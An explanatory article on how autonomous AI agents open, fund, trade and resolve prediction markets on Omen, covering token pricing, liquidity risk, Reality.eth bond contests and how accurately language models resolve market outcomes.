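# How AI agents create and resolve prediction markets on Omen

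## What Omen is and which jobs its agents do

Omen is a prediction market on Gnosis Chain, a blockchain whose currency, xDAI, is worth about one US dollar. Anyone can open a market on a question about the future or trade in an existing one. Since 2023, software agents have done much of this work. These programs have their own wallets, buy a forecast or an answer from an AI service, and act on it without a person approving each step. The best documented agents belong to Olas (formerly Autonolas), a network and token for autonomous agents. The company Valory builds much of the Olas software.

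### Prices, probabilities and tokens

A prediction market sells claims on an event. On Omen these claims are outcome tokens. For a yes-or-no question, a Yes token pays 1 xDAI if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No token does the reverse.

Suppose Yes costs 0.70. A trader who thinks the probability is 80% expects 0.80 back for every 0.70 spent, so buying Yes looks profitable, while a trader who thinks it is 60% would rather buy No at 0.30. Their orders move the price until nobody with money to spend expects to profit by moving it further. People read the price where it settles as the market's probability, so a price of 0.70 means 70%.

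The reading is approximate. Fees make small corrections unprofitable, and a wrong price in a small market may persist because nobody trades against it. Money locked up in a bet could also have earned interest elsewhere. Omen partly offsets this lost interest by letting markets use sDAI, an interest-bearing token, in place of xDAI. Venky, a member of the team behind Omen's newer interface, wrote in the 2024 forum post *Omen 2.0* that sDAI was then earning almost 8 to 10%.

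Anyone can lock 1 xDAI in a contract called the Conditional Token Framework and receive one Yes token and one No token. Because exactly one of the two normally pays out, the pair is worth 1 xDAI, and its holder can swap it back at any time. The locked xDAI covers every winning token, so traders don't have to trust a bookmaker to pay them. The ability to swap also keeps the combined price of Yes and No close to 1 xDAI. If the two together sold for 1.10 xDAI, someone could lock 1 xDAI, sell both tokens and keep the difference. Gnosis, the company that built Omen, wrote the framework, and Polymarket, a far larger market, also runs on it.

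Once the result is final, the contract stores a payout numerator for each outcome and a common denominator. A holder of *y* Yes tokens and *n* No tokens collects (*y* × Yes numerator + *n* × No numerator) ÷ denominator. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters that takes its outcomes from Polymarket, counts a market as resolved when the denominator is above zero and uses payouts of exactly 0 or 1.

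Some questions on Omen also have no proper answer, for example because they are badly written. If the final answer is Invalid, every outcome gets an equal share, as a commenter pointed out in the 2024 debate over funding the new interface. In a yes-or-no market, both tokens then pay 0.50. Regardless of what happened, someone who bought Yes at 0.90 loses 0.40 a token, and someone who bought a long shot at 0.10 gains 0.40.

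### One market from opening to payout

Developer documentation on Mintlify for Gnosis's agent software includes a sample market that helps illustrate the stages. Its question is "Will Bitcoin reach $100k by end of 2025?", and it closes on 31 December 2025, with a 2% trading fee and a $10 opening deposit.

The creator opens the market by putting the question, the possible outcomes, the category and the closing time on the blockchain. It then funds the market with $10, which becomes 10 Yes and 10 No tokens in a liquidity pool. Because the pool holds equal numbers of each, both start at a price of 0.50.

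If an agent then spends $2.50 on Yes, the size of the sample order in the same documentation, Omen's pricing formula gives it about 4.4 tokens at an average of 0.57 each. The price of Yes rises from 0.50 to about 0.61. A single $2.50 order has moved the implied probability by eleven points, which is a reason to be careful about treating an Omen price as a forecast.

Trading ends at the closing time. The question then goes to Reality.eth, a separate question-answering system where anyone can post an answer backed by a bond. An answer that survives its challenge period becomes final, and the token contract can then fix the payouts. Finally, holders redeem their tokens in a separate transaction to collect their payouts. In the example, the trader gets about 4.4 xDAI after Yes, 2.2 after Invalid and nothing after No. If nobody else trades, the creator recovers about 8.1 of the original 10 xDAI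 after Yes and 12.5 after No.

### From Gnosis to Presagio

Gnosis started in 2015 as a prediction-market platform. It built Omen and later handed it to DXdao, an organisation that token holders ran by vote. DXdao gave Omen low priority, and according to Venky, active development ended in 2022. Omen's contracts, which run on a blockchain, kept working, and Gnosis and Olas launched a copy of the old website to see what AI agents could do with the markets.

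The plan for the agents dates from 2023. *The Prediction Agent Economy*, an undated essay by an Olas co-founder, traces it to a meeting between David Minarsch, another Olas co-founder, and Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of Gnosis. They agreed that the cost of human participation had held prediction markets back, and proposed that agents do the work instead. Olas (2024) later argued similarly that, outside politics and sport, few people will do the research needed to trade well. Its retention data came from Polymarket and similar platforms, where 49% of users were still active after one month and under 1% after three. It gave no such figures for Omen.

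Work on a new interface, Presagio, began in March 2024. That September, Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024) asked GnosisDAO, the body of token holders that owns Omen, for $400,000 and 600 GNO, the chain's own token, in *GIP-113*. A Gnosis developer wrote in the discussion that their team had switched to Presagio when the original website went down. Several others objected to the price and the lack of a business case. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* (2025) describes Presagio as backed by the proposal.

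Presagio changed what visitors see far more than how the markets work. Gnosis developers added a contract where agents can upload their predicted probabilities and reasoning, but left the core contracts alone because changing them would have meant coordinating several teams and companies. On 29 January 2026, Olas renamed its trading agent from Prediction Trader to Omenstrat.

### Who does what, and who pays

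Olas divides the work among four kinds of agent: market creators, traders, Mechs and closers. A Mech is an AI service that other agents pay for a probability or an answer. Olas now also calls it a "prediction broker". A closer, or market resolver, reports how the event turned out.

| Role | Pays | Receives | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market creator | The deposit in the liquidity pool | A fee on each trade, and what is left in the pool | Losing part of the deposit to better-informed traders |
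| Trader | The stake, the trading fee and the Mech's charge | 1 xDAI per winning token; staking rewards if it qualifies | The whole stake on a wrong bet |
| Mech | Access to AI models and data | A payment for each request | Running costs with too few customers |
| Market resolver | A Mech's charge for the answer, and a bond | The bond back, sometimes with a wrong answerer's bond | The bond, if the final answer differs |

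In practice, trading agents have had a stronger financial incentive than the agents that create markets. In an essay written when the agents had made some 300,000 transactions, the co-founder admits that market creators "don't really have a profit motive" and simply follow instructions to open markets on current events. Only traders could earn staking rewards at that time. Creators weren't really risking their own money either, because an outside sponsor was in effect funding the markets. According to Venky, every market that an AI agent opened in 2024 came with a budget for liquidity, which GnosisDAO managed.

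Trading agents carry the most obvious risk. According to Olas' *Omenstrat*, the agent scans open markets, buys a forecast through the Mech Marketplace, bets where confidence is highest and collects any winnings once the market is final. The agent's owner supplies the money and takes the profit or loss.

A Mech sells its forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so a bad forecast loses it future customers but no stake. These sales affect how much independent judgement a price contains, because ninety traders who bought the same forecast from the same Mech have added roughly one opinion between them. The price also depends on how much money traders bet rather than how many of them agree. For both reasons, 90% of traders saying Yes can be a weaker signal than the essay suggests.

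Gnosis has a second set of agents, which come from its Gnosis AI division and whose code anyone can run. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Launches New Division Gnosis AI* (2024) reported the division's launch in July of that year. One agent copies markets from other platforms onto Omen, and its sample settings copy five Polymarket questions and put $10 into each. Another looks for markets on related questions and places offsetting bets, with a trade amount of ten cents. The tutorial on Mintlify starts with an agent that picks Yes or No at random and records "I flipped a coin to decide" as its reasoning. A more elaborate agent searches the web, reads the top results and has a language model make the prediction.

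### How much activity, and how much money

Nearly all of the large numbers Olas publishes are transaction counts. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) reported over 13 million transactions in its prediction economy, 10 million of them between agents. Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) counted 14.3 million Omenstrat transactions from July 2023 to 14 June 2026, with about 521,000 in the last 30 days. Gnosis (2026) counted 8.9 million transactions on all of Gnosis Chain in June, so Omenstrat's share was probably around 6%.

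The number of agents has changed little. Olas reported more than 300 active a day in November 2024, Gnosis reported 361 in July 2025, and Olas reported 362 on 14 June 2026. Olas' *Q2 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 600 for April 2025, but that includes Olas agents of every kind. Over the 30 days to mid-June 2026, an average of 375 agents were active each day, and each made about 46 transactions daily.

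Those 46 could include very few bets. Olas's June count includes paying a Mech, taking a position and redeeming it, so a single winning bet can account for three transactions. The January figure also suggests that bets are a small share of transactions. If, as seems likely, the 10 million transactions between agents were mainly purchases of forecasts, at most about 3 million were left for bets, redemptions and everything else.

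Transactions are also nearly free. Gnosis quotes a network fee of $0.0001 per 100,000 units of gas, the measure of computation on the chain. At that rate, 14.3 million transactions of 500,000 units each would cost about $7,000 in total. Staking rewards depend on daily activity, which gives owners a further reason to keep an agent active even when it hasn't found a good bet. One critic of the Presagio grant said its target of 500% growth in transactions wouldn't be hard to reach from a base of ten a day.

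In these announcements, neither Olas nor Gnosis says how many markets agents have opened on Omen, how much money has changed hands or what a typical agent holds. Valory's *Traders monitoring dashboard* charts the amounts bet each week, but only for traders that use Mechs. Olas (2026) gave more detail about Polystrat, its newer agent for Polymarket, reporting nearly 14,700 trades across 1,750 markets by early April. The same two numbers for Omen would be more informative than the 14.3 million figure.

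If every one of the 521,000 transactions had been a $2.50 purchase, the month's trading would have come to about $1.3 million. That is a rough ceiling, since Olas's definition rules out all of them being purchases. Dune's *Prediction Markets* put volume on the major platforms at over $13 billion in November 2025, ten thousand times as much. The $2.50 is an example from the documentation and real stakes may be larger, but they would have to be enormously larger to make the two figures comparable.

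A transaction count also doesn't measure accuracy, since the coin-flipping agent's bets would count as much as well-researched ones. Olas publishes a separate accuracy figure, the share of predictions that turned out right, which was 79% in November 2024 and averaged 68% over the 30 days to mid-June 2026. That figure doesn't account for the price paid for each token. An agent that is right 68% of the time gets back 85 cents on the dollar if it pays 0.80 a token, but makes a good profit if it pays 0.50.

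Little evidence covers the period after June 2026. Gnosis's report for the second quarter doesn't mention Omen, Presagio or Olas. Olas had already retired its original Mech agents in the first quarter, though traders can still hire others through the marketplace. QuickNode's *dune-gilfen05 by Olas* (2026), a registry entry for a single Omen trading agent, shows activity on 19 November 2026 but doesn't specify what kind. This is weak evidence that trading continues, and it doesn't show how much trading there is.

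GnosisDAO has also approved turning Gnosis Chain, which Omen runs on, from an independent blockchain into a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The vote closed on 19 August 2026 with 99.78% in favour, by DefiLlama's count. Cointelegraph's *GnosisDAO approves Gnosis Chain for Ethereum Economic Zone* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the target for a first launch.

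## Writing the questions and funding the markets

Every market on Omen needs a question and a deposit before anyone can trade in it. Valory's market-creator service supplies both. Valory's *Market creator*, the instructions published with the code, describes a loop:

1. The service fetches headlines and summaries of recent news from an outside provider.
2. It sends them to a language model and asks for questions about future events.
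3. It passes the proposed questions to a separate program, the market approval server, where users approve or reject them.
4. It picks one of the approved questions at random.
5. It opens a market on that question and funds the liquidity pool.
6. It withdraws its money from markets that close in a day or less, then starts again.

Whoever runs the service can rewrite the prompt, but has to keep slots for the news, the topics and the event date. The model apparently gets the date from the service and has to find a question that fits it. The other main settings, in a copy stored in March 2025, were these:

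| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4 |
| Topics | Business, science, technology, politics, arts, weather |
| Proposals | Five at a time, at least 30 minutes apart |
| Trading fee | 2% |
| Opening deposit | 0.01 xDAI |
| Time to correct an answer on Reality.eth | One day |

Some of these settings are probably out of date. Olas reported in January 2026 that its trading agent had moved to GPT-4.1, so the creator may have stopped using GPT-4 too. Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) still names the market-creator as the service that opens markets and manages their liquidity, but doesn't give its current settings.

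### Do people approve the questions?

In the documented setup, users approve questions with curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests. A script can send the same requests, so a question can be approved without anyone reading it. An operator would also be tempted to automate approval, because at the default pace the service can propose 240 questions a day, which would take four hours to read at a minute each.

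Olas's public descriptions omit the approval step. Olas (2024) wrote that its prediction platform "removes the need for human intervention entirely", and a copy of Olas's *On-demand Agent-Powered Predictions* stored in June 2026 still described it as "eliminating human participation". *The Prediction Agent Economy* acknowledges that the system "isn't fully autonomous" but doesn't specify which parts need people. Neither Olas nor Valory appears to have published who approves questions in live operation, or how many they reject. The instructions are better evidence of how Valory designed the service than the marketing is, but its operators may have automated the approvals since.

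Approval is the only quality check in the documented loop. Valory describes no separate test for ambiguous wording, for duplicates, or for whether anyone will publish the answer. The service picks from the approved questions at random, so it doesn't favour the best or most urgent ones.

### Copying questions instead

Gnosis's replicate_to_omen agent (Gnosis, 2024) avoids most of the question writing by copying markets from platforms such as Polymarket or Manifold. Before it copies a market, it checks whether Omen already has a similar one.

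A copied question is already worded, and someone else will usually work out the answer. Ecosyste.ms' *gnosis/prediction-market-agent-tooling issues and pull requests*, a public list of changes to Gnosis's code, includes an entry called "Resolve replicated markets" and another that mentions a function for finding resolutions on Manifold. So Gnosis's developers seem to have taken at least some answers from the original platform, along with any mistakes in them.

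A copied market can also lose some of the original's rules. Gnosis's sample code for opening an Omen market has fields for the question, category, language, closing time and outcomes, but no separate field for detailed rules. If the original platform keeps its definitions and exceptions in a separate set of rules, the agent has to fit them into the question or omit them.

Copying questions from another platform also copies its mix of topics. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices and sport, and that Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym. In ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, 468 of the 914 questions from Polymarket were about sport. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model tested on such questions may find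 and repeat the human forecast. An Omen trader can likewise look up Polymarket's price before betting on the copy, so a good record on copied markets would be weak evidence that the agents can forecast.

### How questions fail

As an illustration, suppose the day's headlines are about a hurricane and a language model proposes this:

> Will another serious hurricane hit soon?

Traders could disagree about "serious", "hit" and "soon", and about which ocean the question covers. A sounder version would be:

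> Between 00:00 UTC on 1 August 2027 and 23:59 UTC on 31 August 2027, will the US National Hurricane Center report sustained winds of at least 111 mph in any Atlantic hurricane, according to the public advisories on its website?

The rewrite replaces "serious" with a number, the threshold for a Category 3 storm. It also specifies the dates and time zone, and names a source that publishes routinely. Specifying the advisories keeps the answer clear even if the center revises its estimate of a storm's strength months later.

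Missing sources are harder to spot than vague words, because a question can read well and still have no answer that anyone can find. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models invented sources when they wrote questions without doing research first. The models also wrote plausible questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been postponed to 2026. Valory's service looks vulnerable to both problems, since the documented prompt gives the model headlines and summaries but no further research.

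A service that reads the news every half hour risks creating duplicate markets, because the same story stays in the headlines for days. Two markets on one question split the traders' money, which makes each price easier to move, and they could resolve to different answers. Gnosis lists a cleaner agent that looks for duplicate, stale and invalid markets, but its documentation is vague about what the agent does when it finds one.

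Traders can partly protect themselves from bad questions. The standard trader in prediction-market-agent-tooling's *Deploy Module*, part of Gnosis's library for building agents, uses a paid OpenAI model to judge whether a question is predictable and valid, and skips it if not. But the bad market stays open to everyone else, and each trader pays for a check that the creator could have made once, before opening the market.

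Relying on the news may bias the questions too. Paleka and colleagues point out that journalists report what happened, but seldom report that something didn't happen when nobody expected it to. Questions that a model writes from articles about past events therefore lean towards things that occurred, and contain details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. Their example is a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

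That criticism applies to questions written after the event to test forecasters on the past. Omen's creators write questions beforehand, so a headline can influence the topic but can't reveal an outcome that hasn't happened. Their questions may even be biased the other way, toward No. Of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated in advance, mainly from news, only 29% resolved Yes. Questions about whether a big institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. The greater danger for Omen is probably that a model will read an article about something that has already happened and write a question as if the outcome were still unknown.

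### What stricter checks can achieve

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used a much stricter process than the one Valory documents. They started from 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts for large US companies. An AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added precise criteria for resolving them. This produced 14,073 drafts. Separate agents then rated every draft for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could find the answer later. Only drafts with the top rating on all three were kept, and removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of the original drafts.

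The questions were about events up to the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand.

The expert found that three of the 100 questions had no proper answer. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the required sources didn't publish the data for the other two. The automated system got four outcomes wrong: one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and definite answers to two questions that should have had none. Bosse and colleagues estimate from these counts that about 96% of their questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. These estimates are one percentage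 point below the raw rates because they allow for the small sample.

FutureSearch also says that its questions are better than those of Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people curate the questions and about 8% have been annulled. The sample is too small to show that, because the plausible range for FutureSearch's annulment rate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus figure. Expert forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting. A flawed question often resolves without trouble, which may be why the annulment rate is lower than the share the experts called flawed.

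Skill improved forecasts on these questions. Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts by their average squared error, where zero is perfect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Answering 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. A market needs questions like these because traders have no reason to pay for research that doesn't improve their forecasts.

Writing questions in advance avoids several of the faults that Paleka and colleagues describe, but not all of them. Topics still follow the news. Diplomacy over the Gaza war accounted for 8% of FutureSearch's questions, and very few were about science. Some questions are also still resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% for an earlier system that used AI search to resolve questions, close to FutureSearch's 5%. They show that such errors can give forecasters a reason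 to avoid extreme probabilities, and the errors can keep market prices away from extremes in the same way. If 5% of markets with a certain outcome paid the wrong side, a token for that outcome would be worth about 0.95, and a trader who bought it at 0.97 would lose money on average.

Most of the agents' trouble came from questions whose answers are in a searchable database, such as the US Treasury's sanctions list, and questions that required them to establish that something obscure hadn't happened. Finding no news of an obscure event proves little. Question-writers can avoid both problems by asking about events that several outlets would be sure to report, but they would have to give up the niche topics that Olas wants its agents to cover.

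None of these figures comes from Omen, and 96% is probably too high for it. FutureSearch discarded almost 90% of drafts that agents had already researched on the web, though some of those were probably usable. Unless the people or scripts on Valory's approval server are similarly strict, questions that GPT-4 wrote from headlines are likely to be a good deal worse than the ones FutureSearch kept.

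### How the deposit sets the price

Once the creator has funded the pool, the price depends only on the tokens in it. For a yes-or-no question, the formula in prediction-market-agent-tooling's *Markets Module* comes to:

price of Yes = No tokens ÷ (Yes tokens + No tokens)

The scarcer Yes tokens become, the more they cost. When someone buys Yes, the contract turns the payment into equal numbers of Yes and No tokens and adds them to the pool. It then sends the buyer enough Yes tokens to return the product of the two balances to its previous value.

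Without fees, spending 1 xDAI on Yes tokens in a pool of 10 Yes and 10 No tokens first raises both balances to 11. The product of the balances must return to 100, so the pool keeps 100 ÷ 11, or about 9.09, Yes tokens and the buyer receives the other 1.91. The price of Yes is now 11 ÷ 20.09, or about 0.55.

In a pool of 1 Yes and 1 No token, the same purchase leaves half a Yes token and 2 No tokens, and raises the Yes price from 0.50 to 0.80. With the documented default funding of 0.01 xDAI, a one-cent purchase does the same, and a 1 xDAI purchase raises the price to 0.9999. The default looks like a setting for tests. Traders could together win at most one cent from such a pool, so paying a Mech for a forecast would hardly be worthwhile.

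### What the funder can lose

A larger deposit gives a steadier price, but it also puts more of the creator's money at risk. As traders buy the likely winner, the pool fills up with the likely loser. For a deposit of 10 xDAI, again ignoring fees:

| Price of Yes | Creator recovers if Yes wins | Creator recovers if No wins | Value of the pool at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
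| 0.80 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 2 |

The attractive right-hand outcomes are rare if the price is accurate. At a price of 0.99 for Yes, No should win about once in a hundred markets. Usually, traders move the price towards the correct answer, and the creator loses most of the deposit to them.

Fees cover only a small part of this loss. Pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.99 takes about 90 xDAI of purchases. At a 2% fee, these earn the creator about 1.8 xDAI, against a loss of 9 xDAI. To break even, the creator needs a lot of trading in both directions. Otherwise, the deposit is in effect a subsidy to traders for their information.

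Badly chosen questions waste that subsidy. If Omen's questions resolved Yes as rarely as FutureSearch's did, an agent could profit without any research by being first to buy No in every new market, since pools open at 0.50. Spending 1 xDAI on No in a pool of 10 Yes and 10 No tokens would return about 1.35 xDAI on average. The creator would be paying to learn that most proposed events don't happen, which it could have allowed for when choosing questions.

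A question whose answer is already known costs the market's creator even more. Gnosis built an agent to exploit such questions, probably in early 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *gnosis/prediction-market-agent issues and pull requests* records the proposal for an agent that targets Omen markets that are still open although the outcome is known. A later entry suggests first checking whether the outcome should be known yet, to save on web searches. If such an agent finds a market at 0.50 whose answer is certainly Yes, it can buy 15 Yes tokens for 10 xDAI and make a profit of 5 xDAI, all of it from the creator's deposit. The trade makes the price more accurate, but only by adding information that was already public.

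This can happen even when a question is well worded. In the hurricane example, a storm with winds of 120 mph on 10 August would make Yes certain three weeks before trading ended. Any question about whether something will happen by a deadline has the same weakness, because the event can happen early, whereas No usually isn't certain until the deadline.

Withdrawing the deposit early limits the creator's losses. Valory doesn't explain the rule, but traders are most likely to learn the answer on the last day before closing. Suppose the price is 0.80 when the creator withdraws. It receives 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, swaps five pairs for 5 xDAI and keeps 15 No tokens in case No wins. If news on the last day then shows that the answer is Yes, the creator has kept 5 xDAI. If it had left the money in while traders drove the price to 0.99, it would have kept about 1 xDAI. But withdrawal can't recover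 what the pool has already lost, and it doesn't help with the storm on 10 August.

Once the creator withdraws its funds, traders have nothing to trade against unless somebody else has also funded the pool. An agent that bought Yes at 0.60 can't sell at 0.80 for a profit or get out when bad news arrives. It has to hold its tokens through the last day and then for at least another day while others can correct the reported answer. The last price is also less useful as a forecast because it leaves out whatever people learned on the final day.

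## Reporting the outcome on Reality.eth

Reality.eth, which settles Omen's markets, relies on people and agents to back correct answers with money and outbid wrong ones, because it has no information source of its own.

### From the first answer to the last

Reality.eth's *White paper* describes the procedure. For the hurricane question above, it would work like this:

1. Whoever asks the question chooses a waiting period and an arbitrator, an outside decision-maker that can settle the answer for a fee.
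2. Once the question opens, an agent answers Yes and posts a bond of, say, 0.01 xDAI. The waiting period begins.
3. If the period ends without another answer, Yes is final and the agent can take its bond back.
4. Anyone who disagrees can answer No, with a bond at least twice as large as the last one. The waiting period then starts again, and supporters of Yes can double the bond in turn.
5. Until an answer is final, anyone can pay the arbitrator to decide. The question then stays frozen until the ruling.

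People who backed the final answer get their bonds back and share the bonds posted on other answers. If nobody contests a correct first answer, the person who gave it gets only their bond back, unless the asker offered a bounty.

Nobody can change a question's waiting period or arbitrator later. Reality.eth's *Contract Internals* explains that the contract computes the question's identifier from these settings and, in version 3, from a minimum bond. The settings can differ between markets. Valory's market creator sets a waiting period of one day by default, while Gnosis's agent library moved to three days, according to release notes in Safety's *Prediction-market-agent-tooling*. If four bids each arrived just before the waiting period ended, traders would wait almost four days for their money under Valory's setting and almost twelve under Gnosis's.

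### What an Invalid answer pays

People can also answer Invalid, which makes every Yes and No token worth 0.50 xDAI. A trader who had spent 1 xDAI on 20 No tokens at 0.05 each would collect 10 xDAI. Holders of low-priced tokens therefore have a reason to answer Invalid even when the question is valid.

The market's creator can also gain from an Invalid answer. In the 10 xDAI pool described earlier, a Yes price of 0.80 leaves 5 Yes and 20 No tokens, which are worth 5 xDAI to the creator if Yes wins but 12.5 xDAI if the answer is Invalid. At a Yes price of 0.99, the creator would receive about 50 xDAI from an Invalid answer, at the expense of traders who had bought Yes. An operator that runs both a market creator and a resolver would therefore make more from Invalid than from the likely answer.

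Seer also uses Reality.eth but handles invalid questions differently. In the number-range markets covered by its *RealityProxy*, traders can bet that a question is faulty by holding a separate Invalid token. If it is, that token receives the whole payout and holders of ordinary outcomes get nothing. Omen lacks a way to report that a question came too early. A commenter on the funding proposal by Venky and colleagues argued that letting such questions reopen would reduce the number that end as Invalid.

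### How Valory's resolver answers and challenges

Valory created the public code repository for its market-resolver on 30 March 2026. The service watches markets from a list of creators that its operator supplies, so it doesn't necessarily cover all of Omen. In each cycle it first collects any money it is owed from earlier markets, then deals with one market, giving priority to those where it has an answer to challenge. What it does depends on who has answered:

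- If nobody has, it asks a Mech and posts the Mech's answer.
- If the answer comes from an address on its trusted list, it accepts the answer without checking.
- If the answer comes from anyone else, it asks a Mech and challenges the answer if the Mech disagrees.
- If someone overturns an answer that the resolver gave, it challenges back using the Mech's original evaluation.

A cycle takes three to five minutes, which allows 288 to 480 markets a day. That should be enough, since the market creator proposes at most 240 questions a day at its default pace.

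The trusted list is empty by default. An operator might reasonably add its other agents, because checking their answers with the same Mech would mostly repeat work. However, if a trusted agent submits a wrong answer, either by mistake or because someone stole its key, the resolver will not challenge it.

Reusing the first evaluation saves a Mech's fee and lets the resolver respond immediately. It also prevents a rival from making the resolver pay for new evaluations by repeatedly overturning the same answer. But the resolver doesn't check whether the rival is right. If the Mech misread the hurricane center's advisories, or searched before the last one came out, the resolver would stake more money on the same mistake. In a contest that starts at 0.01 xDAI, reuse saves at most one fee under the default settings, so the resolver could usually afford a fresh check.

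### Where the resolver stops bidding

By default, the resolver starts with a bond of 0.01 xDAI and won't post more than 0.04. If each side posts the minimum, the bidding goes as follows:

| Bond in xDAI | If the resolver answers first | If a rival answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Resolver | Rival |
| 0.02 | Rival | Resolver |
| 0.04 | Resolver | Rival |
| 0.08 | Rival | Resolver stops |
| 0.16 | Resolver stops | |

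A rival can also skip most of these steps by posting any bond above 0.02 xDAI, or about two cents. The resolver then posts no further bond, because its next one would have to exceed 0.04 xDAI. The rival gets its bond back if nobody else objects.

The possible gain is much larger. When the 10 xDAI pool has a Yes price of 0.80, 1 xDAI buys about 4.3 No tokens. If the correct answer is Yes but a false No becomes final, those tokens pay about 4.3 xDAI.

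The limit mainly protects the operator's money. If the resolver answers first and is wrong, it can lose at most 0.05 xDAI. With a limit of 10 xDAI, a rival would have to post more than 5 xDAI to stop the resolver from challenging its answer, which is a more serious obstacle in a market this small. But a rival who knew that the Mech was wrong could then take about 10 xDAI from the resolver, so a higher limit makes sense only if the Mech is reliable.

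These are the defaults in the published instructions, and an operator can change them. The bonds the resolver posts are public on Gnosis Chain, so anyone can check which settings it seems to be using.

### Who else can object

Once the resolver stops, the market depends on other people and agents to notice a wrong answer. The bonds alone pay little for correcting one. Suppose the resolver correctly answered Yes and a rival then posted 0.08 xDAI for No. A newcomer has to post 0.16 xDAI to restore Yes. If Yes becomes final, the newcomer wins the rival's 0.08 but owes the resolver 0.04 for having given the same answer earlier. Risking 0.16 xDAI to gain 0.04 is worthwhile only for someone more than 80% sure of winning, before counting the cost of any research.

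Traders who hold the correct token have a better reason to act. Someone with 10 Yes tokens would lose 10 xDAI if a false No became final. They can post 5 xDAI for Yes and get it back if Yes wins. A rival would then have to post at least 10 xDAI to answer No again. This works only if the trader notices the false answer during the waiting period. Olas describes its trading agent as collecting winnings from final markets, but doesn't mention it checking the answers that decide them.

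Gnosis wrote an agent called ofv_challenger that looks for incorrect answers on Reality.eth and challenges them. As of April 2025, Gnosis listed it among the agents anyone could run, but that doesn't mean anybody is running it now.

Badly worded questions weaken all of these checks. Reality.eth warns that people may hesitate to correct a clearly wrong answer when several others are plausible, because the one they back might not become the final answer. It also warns that someone could flood the system with correctly answered questions to make wrongly answered ones harder to find. Low transaction fees, like those on Gnosis Chain, make such flooding cheaper.

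Arbitration is the last resort. Kleros, an arbitration service, explains in *Cross-Chain Realitio Proxy* that a person who wants a ruling on a Gnosis Chain dispute requests it and pays the fee on the main Ethereum blockchain. An agent that holds only xDAI would first need ether, Ethereum's currency. The documented cycle of Valory's resolver also has no step for requesting arbitration.

A trader also has to gain enough from arbitration to justify the fee. The trader in the earlier example, who held about 4.4 Yes tokens, would gain at most 4.4 xDAI by overturning a false No, plus any bonds won. If arbitration cost, hypothetically, $50, that trader would be better off accepting the loss. Reality.eth is designed on the assumption that bonds will grow until the losing side's money covers the cost of a ruling. Starting from 0.01 xDAI, the bond would have to double thirteen times to pass $50. Larger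 increases would get there in fewer steps, but someone would still have to risk that much over a market that opened with a $10 deposit.

Arbitration can therefore protect large markets, but it is a weak safeguard for small ones, which depend heavily on the Mech getting the answer right the first time.

### How accurately language models resolve markets

The best evidence comes from larger markets. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains, tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The system reworded each question to make the dates explicit, then collected full web pages and extracted an answer. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that the system got 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes right.

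Tarun Kota at Yale ran a harder test in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), giving three models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange whose staff decide outcomes. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and one from OpenAI, identified as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. The models answered separately, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the result.

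| Subject | Chainlink's system | Kota's three-model vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Sports questions are easy to resolve because a league publishes one official result. Chainlink's system had more trouble with questions about counts and sequences, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in a month, which news stories rarely report.

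Chainlink's overall figure probably overstates the accuracy to expect on Omen. Its test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get a lot of news coverage. Kota also points out that the test didn't exclude events GPT-4o might have learned about in training. Bosse and colleagues' system did better, answering about 95% of questions correctly, but those questions had already passed strict checks.

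Missing evidence caused some of the errors in Kota's test. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No because the pages didn't report the rise, so asking another model to read the same pages wouldn't have helped.

Voting among the three models raised accuracy only slightly, from 82.4% for the best single model to 83.4%, a difference of twelve questions. If the models' errors had been independent, voting should have reached about 91%, but the models tended to fail on the same questions.

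Letting the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers apparently lowered accuracy to 76%. Kota thinks confident but wrong models persuaded the others, though Kota's own counts don't support that. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, yet the debating system got 80 fewer right than the voting system on the questions both answered. Even before the debate, the debating system's unanimous answers were less accurate than the voting system's, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

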